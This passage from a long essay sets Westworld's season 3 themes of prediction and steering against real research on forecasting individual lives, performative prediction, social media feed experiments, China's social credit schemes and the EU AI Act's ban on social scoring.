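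In interviews after the finale, the producers talked more about Dolores's choice than about Caleb's. Nolan and Denise Thé, an executive producer who wrote the episode with him, gave one of these interviews to TheWrap (*‘Westworld’ EPs on Dolores’ Finale Fate, Hale’s New Plan*). Nolan said Joy couldn't take part. He described Dolores as "forgiving humanity and trying to help it, trying to free it". Thé compared her to a child who grows up to take care of a parent. The comparison is touching but a little awkward, because Serac also thinks he is taking care of people who can't manage for themselves.

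All three spoke to *Deadline*. Shepherd's *Westworld showrunners answer one of our biggest questions* quotes Thé's answer that Dolores was surprised to find humans "enslaved in many ways like hosts". Joy's stated aim for the finale is much less philosophical. At the season's premiere, she and Nolan told Entertainment Tonight that they wanted to blow fans' minds (*'Westworld' Cast on the Season 3 Finale 'Cliffhanger' (Exclusive)*).

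### Being predictable and being steered

The season's own scenes suggest that being predictable, being steered and being steered without knowing it are different things, though the season tends to treat them as a single loss of freedom. When Dolores orders Caleb's usual meal at the diner, she predicts him exactly, and he still gets what he likes. The outliers in Serac's facility are among the least predictable people in the story and are also the least free.

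Steering restricts people whether or not they know about it. An employer who rejects Caleb because of a forecast denies him a job, and reading his file doesn't change that. The file does give him a chance to object, or to look for an employer who ignores the system. So when Dolores released the files, she ended the secrecy, but the steering continued until Caleb erased the machine.

Knowing about the steering is not always enough to keep a person free. Serac knows about it and has agreed to it, but he begs for the connection back when he loses it. By then he may no longer be able to give it up, and consent is worth much less if a person can't withdraw it.

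Caleb's assistant and Dolores are also machines that guide him. Dolores even uses the system's methods, bribing a sniper through the Rico app to shoot his own colleagues. Den of Geek's *Westworld Season 3 Episode 8 Review* notes that this is the trick once used on Caleb, and adds that people can be bought only if they choose to be. The season can hardly show that all guidance by machines destroys freedom when its heroes depend on so much of it. It makes a better case against guidance that is secret or that people can't refuse.

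The characters rarely make these distinctions in their speeches, which may be why Paste thought the season left its questions about free will no clearer than before. Jaworski, in *‘Westworld’ reinvents itself in the season 3 finale*, admired the show's ambition but found a twist in the season "wholly simplistic". The season also never follows an ordinary person who can see Rehoboam's advice, is free to ignore it, and decides to take it, which would be the fairest test of Serac's idea.

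## Can real systems predict and steer a life?

Serac's plan depends on a machine being able to predict what one person will do years from now and move that person onto a different path. Researchers have tested both abilities. Forecasts of individual lives have mostly been inaccurate, but researchers have found that steering people doesn't require accurate forecasts.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

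*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reported the results of a contest to predict how families' lives would turn out. It was published on March 30, 2020, two weeks after Rehoboam first appeared on television. The contest used data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Over the years, the study's staff had interviewed parents, teachers and the children, and had visited their homes.

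Contestants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. For half of the families they also received six outcomes from age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship, whether it had been evicted, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken job training. They had to predict those outcomes for the other families. Valid entries came from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning.

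The organizers scored each entry by R², the fraction by which it reduced total squared error compared with guessing the average for everyone. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one no better than guessing the average scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes.

A much simpler model predicted almost as well as the winners, using only the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and education when the child was born, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something similar. The teams' forecasts were also closer to each other than to the actual outcomes, so a more sophisticated method would probably not have helped much. For eviction, job loss and job training, the large errors were for families that had experienced the event.

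If one family in 200 is evicted, a program that always answers "no eviction" is right 99.5 percent of the time but never warns the families who will lose their homes. This is a reason to be suspicious of the show's claim that Rehoboam can predict 99.5 percent of humanity.

The contest covered only six outcomes, and machine learning has changed a great deal since then. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used survey data from the same families to try to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31 percent of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. The median advantage of the chosen model over one with a single variable was 0.01.

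A few outcomes were far more predictable. R² reached 0.63 for whether the caregiver was married to the child's other parent, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. These mostly carry over from one year to the next. For height, a model given only the child's sex and height percentile at age nine did about as well as the elaborate one.

Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods on half of a fairly small survey, and they expect that newer methods or larger datasets could give better results. Rehoboam could be defended on this basis, since it has vastly more data than any survey.

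### Records of whole countries

The nearest real equivalent to Rehoboam's data is in northern Europe, where governments keep linked records on entire populations. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) describes life2vec, a model built from Danish registers that represents a life as text. A diagnosis, a salary payment or a change of address becomes a short sentence in an artificial language. A transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, learns which events tend to go together.

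The researchers used life2vec and records from 2008 to 2015 to predict which people, aged roughly 30 to 55, would die in the next four years. It scored 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, 11 percent better than the models they compared it with. They also had it predict answers to four questions about extraversion, such as whether a person feels cheerful on most days. It beat random guessing, but clearly outperformed an older kind of neural network on only two of the four.

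Savcisens and colleagues present this as proof that accurate individual predictions are possible. It is a real advance on a problem made hard by how few people die at those ages, but a model scoring 0.41 still makes many errors. Of five people they examined who had died despite a low predicted risk, two died in accidents, two of cancer and one of a heart attack. Rehoboam's forecast for Caleb is far more specific, naming the pier where he will die. The Danish team also stress that the rules on their data strictly forbid using the model to make decisions about individuals.

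Forecasts of a whole lifespan from basic social data have done much worse. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* reports an R² of 0.013 for age at death, with most predictions between 76 and 82, whereas a card at the Incite dinner in Westworld promised one guest 109 years. Medical histories contain more useful information. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* describes Delphi-2M, a model trained on data from 400,000 British volunteers to predict rates of more than 1,000 diseases. It can estimate the likely burden of disease up to 20 years ahead. A hospital can use such rates for planning without knowing which of its patients will fall ill.

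The toughest test of the "more data" defence was a Dutch contest reported by Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) in *Births are difficult to predict*. In it, 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some used a survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people. Others used government records on nearly six million people, including income, education, housing and family networks.

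The best model using the government records identified 64 percent of the people who went on to have a child. Of those it predicted would have one, only 55 percent did. Its F1 score, which combines those two rates on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.59. An adapted version of life2vec and a language model trained on the same records each scored 0.57, slightly behind a conventional method based on decision trees. Beyond about 100,000 people, extra training data made very little difference.

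The best survey model scored 0.76. Part of its lead came from a higher share of new parents in the survey, but after an adjustment for this it still scored 0.63. Much of its advantage came from asking people whether they intended to have children, and when. A model using only those answers scored 0.64. Tax records don't contain people's intentions, though Incite might be able to work them out from people's texts.

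Sivak and colleagues also estimated how well any model could predict births. They simulated couples whose plans were fully known, leaving only conception, pregnancy and contraceptive failure to chance. The best possible F1 score was between about 0.86 and 0.96, depending on the data and on how many births resulted from failed contraception. The actual models therefore had plenty of room to improve, but no model could remove all the uncertainty. The uncertainty that remains is probably greater than these scores suggest, because the simulation ignored chance in meeting a partner or losing a job.

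### Language models and the mirror world

Language models add a general knowledge of how lives tend to go, which older methods lacked. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) further trained a 24-billion-parameter model on the life histories of about 52,000 Germans, written as plain-language records, and tested it on 13,000 others. Given part of a person's history, the model predicted the type of the next event correctly 61.6 percent of the time, against 58.2 percent for the best conventional method. It got both the event and the person's age right 35.3 percent of the time, more than double the next-best method's 15 percent.

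The improvement in timing is impressive, though some of the events were easy to guess, such as the end of school or military service that had already begun. The team also assigned retirement at 67 to anyone without an earlier retirement on record, which built some predictable events into the data. Job changes and marriages are closer to what Rehoboam would need to foresee. Liu and colleagues say the model produces a single future for each person with no reliable estimate of how likely it is, and that this must change before anyone applies it to individuals.

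Models can predict some traits from surprisingly little text. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that models could predict cognition and education from essays by British children born in 1958, about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessment. But these are broad characteristics, and knowing them doesn't tell anyone when a person will marry.

Researchers have also tried to build something like Dolores's "mirror world" with digital twins. A digital twin here is a language model given a lot of information about a real person so that it can answer questions as that person would. The results look contradictory at first. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports an average correlation of only 0.20 between the twins' answers and the real people's, with the twins barely more accurate than a generic model. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce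 Human Measurement?* (2026) cites twins that were given more than 500 of each person's earlier answers and were right 71.7 percent of the time. That is nearly 88 percent of the rate at which people matched their own answers when asked the same questions twice.

A digital twin can be right about most people without capturing how they differ, because people agree on a lot. If four out of five people say they like their neighbours, a twin that always answers yes will be right about most of them without using any information about them as individuals. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) makes this point about personality tests, where low average error often meant that a model's predictions stayed close to its estimate for people in general. GPT-4 was a partial exception for some traits.

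Newer models or more intimate data could still produce better forecasts. The Dutch contest closed in October 2024, and its register data left out medical treatment and private messages. Joy's "digital trail" contains much more, and AI assistants can now read some of it. In January 2026, Google introduced Personal Intelligence, a feature that, according to Google, lets its Gemini assistant draw on a user's Gmail, photos and past searches, with permission. Google offers this as a way to get more useful answers, and having a good record of someone's past doesn't mean a system can forecast their life.

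### How a weak forecast can come true

Steering people is different from predicting what they will do, but a published forecast can do both. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could reliably forecast an economy, because people would react to any forecast they trusted and so change the result. In the 1950s Herbert Simon and others replied that a public forecast can still be right. If a newspaper publishes a candidate's expected share of the vote, and voters' response changes smoothly with the published figure, at least one figure will produce exactly the result it predicts.

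In *Performative Prediction* (2023), Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the modern version of this idea to 2020 work by Juan Perdomo and colleagues. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the world supplies the data and the model fits it, but in performative prediction the data depends on which model is in use. This helps the forecast come true in Nolan's Netflix example. It can also make a forecast false, as when a traffic app reports that a road is clear and drivers fill it.

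A hiring example with invented numbers shows how this could happen to someone like Caleb. A thousand equally capable people apply for 500 jobs. Those hired have an 80 percent chance of being in steady work a year later, and those turned down have a 30 percent chance. At first employers choose at random. Then a company sells them a score based on something irrelevant, such as the last digit of a phone number, which rates half the applicants high and half low. The company predicts that high scorers will be in steady work and low scorers won't. Every employer then hires only high scorers.

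| Result after one year (invented numbers) | Random hiring | Hiring by score |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers in steady work | 275 of 500 | 400 of 500 |
| Low scorers in steady work | 275 of 500 | 150 of 500 |
| Correct predictions | 500 of 1,000 | 750 of 1,000 |

The score was no better than a coin toss when the company introduced it. A year later it is right three times out of four, although nobody has improved it. 125 low scorers have lost the steady work they would otherwise have had. National statistics would not show this loss, because the total number of people in work is the same.

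Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish between learning, which reduces a model's errors by fitting it to the world as it is, and steering, which reduces them by changing the world to fit the model better. Here the error rate falls from 50 to 25 percent, entirely because of steering.

If the company now retrains its model on the new records, it will find that low scorers end up out of work, and it will keep the score. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model stable when the data it helps to produce gives no reason to replace it, and they compare this to an echo chamber. A score that rated the other half of the applicants low would have seemed just as accurate. To expose the flaw in either score, the company would have to hire some low scorers anyway. In this example, 80 percent of them would still be in steady work a year later.

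Medicine has the same problem, with higher stakes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours lose the treatment, although it would have helped them most. They die sooner, which makes the model look more accurate than before. Under the paper's conditions, a model that predicted poorly on past records was as likely to make self-fulfilling predictions as one that predicted well.

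Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves more generally that it is always possible to predict social events accurately, however the predictions affect them. But he also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. This accuracy is statistical, so the hiring score gets the chances right for each group but does not identify which 150 low scorers will find steady work.

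The example depends on every employer using the same score. If only one in ten used it, a low scorer could apply to the other nine, and the records would barely change. The show is right to have one company supply the forecasts, since a mediocre model that everyone consults can do more harm than an excellent one that few people use.

### How far a feed moves people

Unlike an employer, who can refuse somebody a job, a social media company has to influence people who can look away. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) measures this influence with an experiment that changed what 1,256 consenting users of X saw for ten days during the 2024 American presidential campaign. A language model picked out posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility toward the other party, and software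 moved those posts up the feed for some people and down for others. *Science* published the study in 2025.

Participants rated their feelings toward the other party on a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts became about two points warmer than a comparison group, and those who saw more became about two points colder. The increase in hostile posts also made people sadder and angrier straight away. The researchers compared the shift in warmth to roughly three years of ordinary change in American attitudes.

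That is a large effect for ten days and one kind of post, but it is hardly control. A two-point change would be hard to notice in a friend, and a change in feelings toward a party may not change how someone votes. A ten-day experiment also can't show whether the effect would build up over years or wear off.

Still, nobody had to forecast any participant's life to produce it, which fits both Joy's worry about simple algorithms and Nolan's concession that the technologies don't really work yet.

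### Scores in China and Europe

China has no national score that ranks every citizen, though people looking for a real Rehoboam often say it does. Its social credit system, outlined in a 2014 government plan, is a loose collection of blacklists, local experiments and official records, many of them about companies. The courts run the best-known blacklist, and can stop people who defy a judgment, often by not paying a debt, from buying plane or high-speed rail tickets. The city of Rongcheng did score its residents, starting each at 1,000 points. Sesame Credit, which many foreign reports confused with the government's system, is a private company's optional score.

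These schemes can be harsh, but they mostly punish people for things officials say they have already done, while Caleb's employers reject him for something he hasn't done. The software that lenders and recruiters use to estimate risk, in China or elsewhere, is a closer match.

The European Union's AI Act bans social scoring. The ban covers AI systems that rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, whether known, inferred or predicted. It applies when the score leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to bad treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. Both companies and governments have to obey it. The ban took effect on February 2, 2025, and since that August the law has allowed fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

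Incite would probably break this law by using Caleb's medical visits and romantic history to keep him out of jobs. But an employer who scored applicants only on their work records could well fall outside the ban. The act treats most hiring software as high-risk rather than banned, so companies may sell it if they meet requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight.
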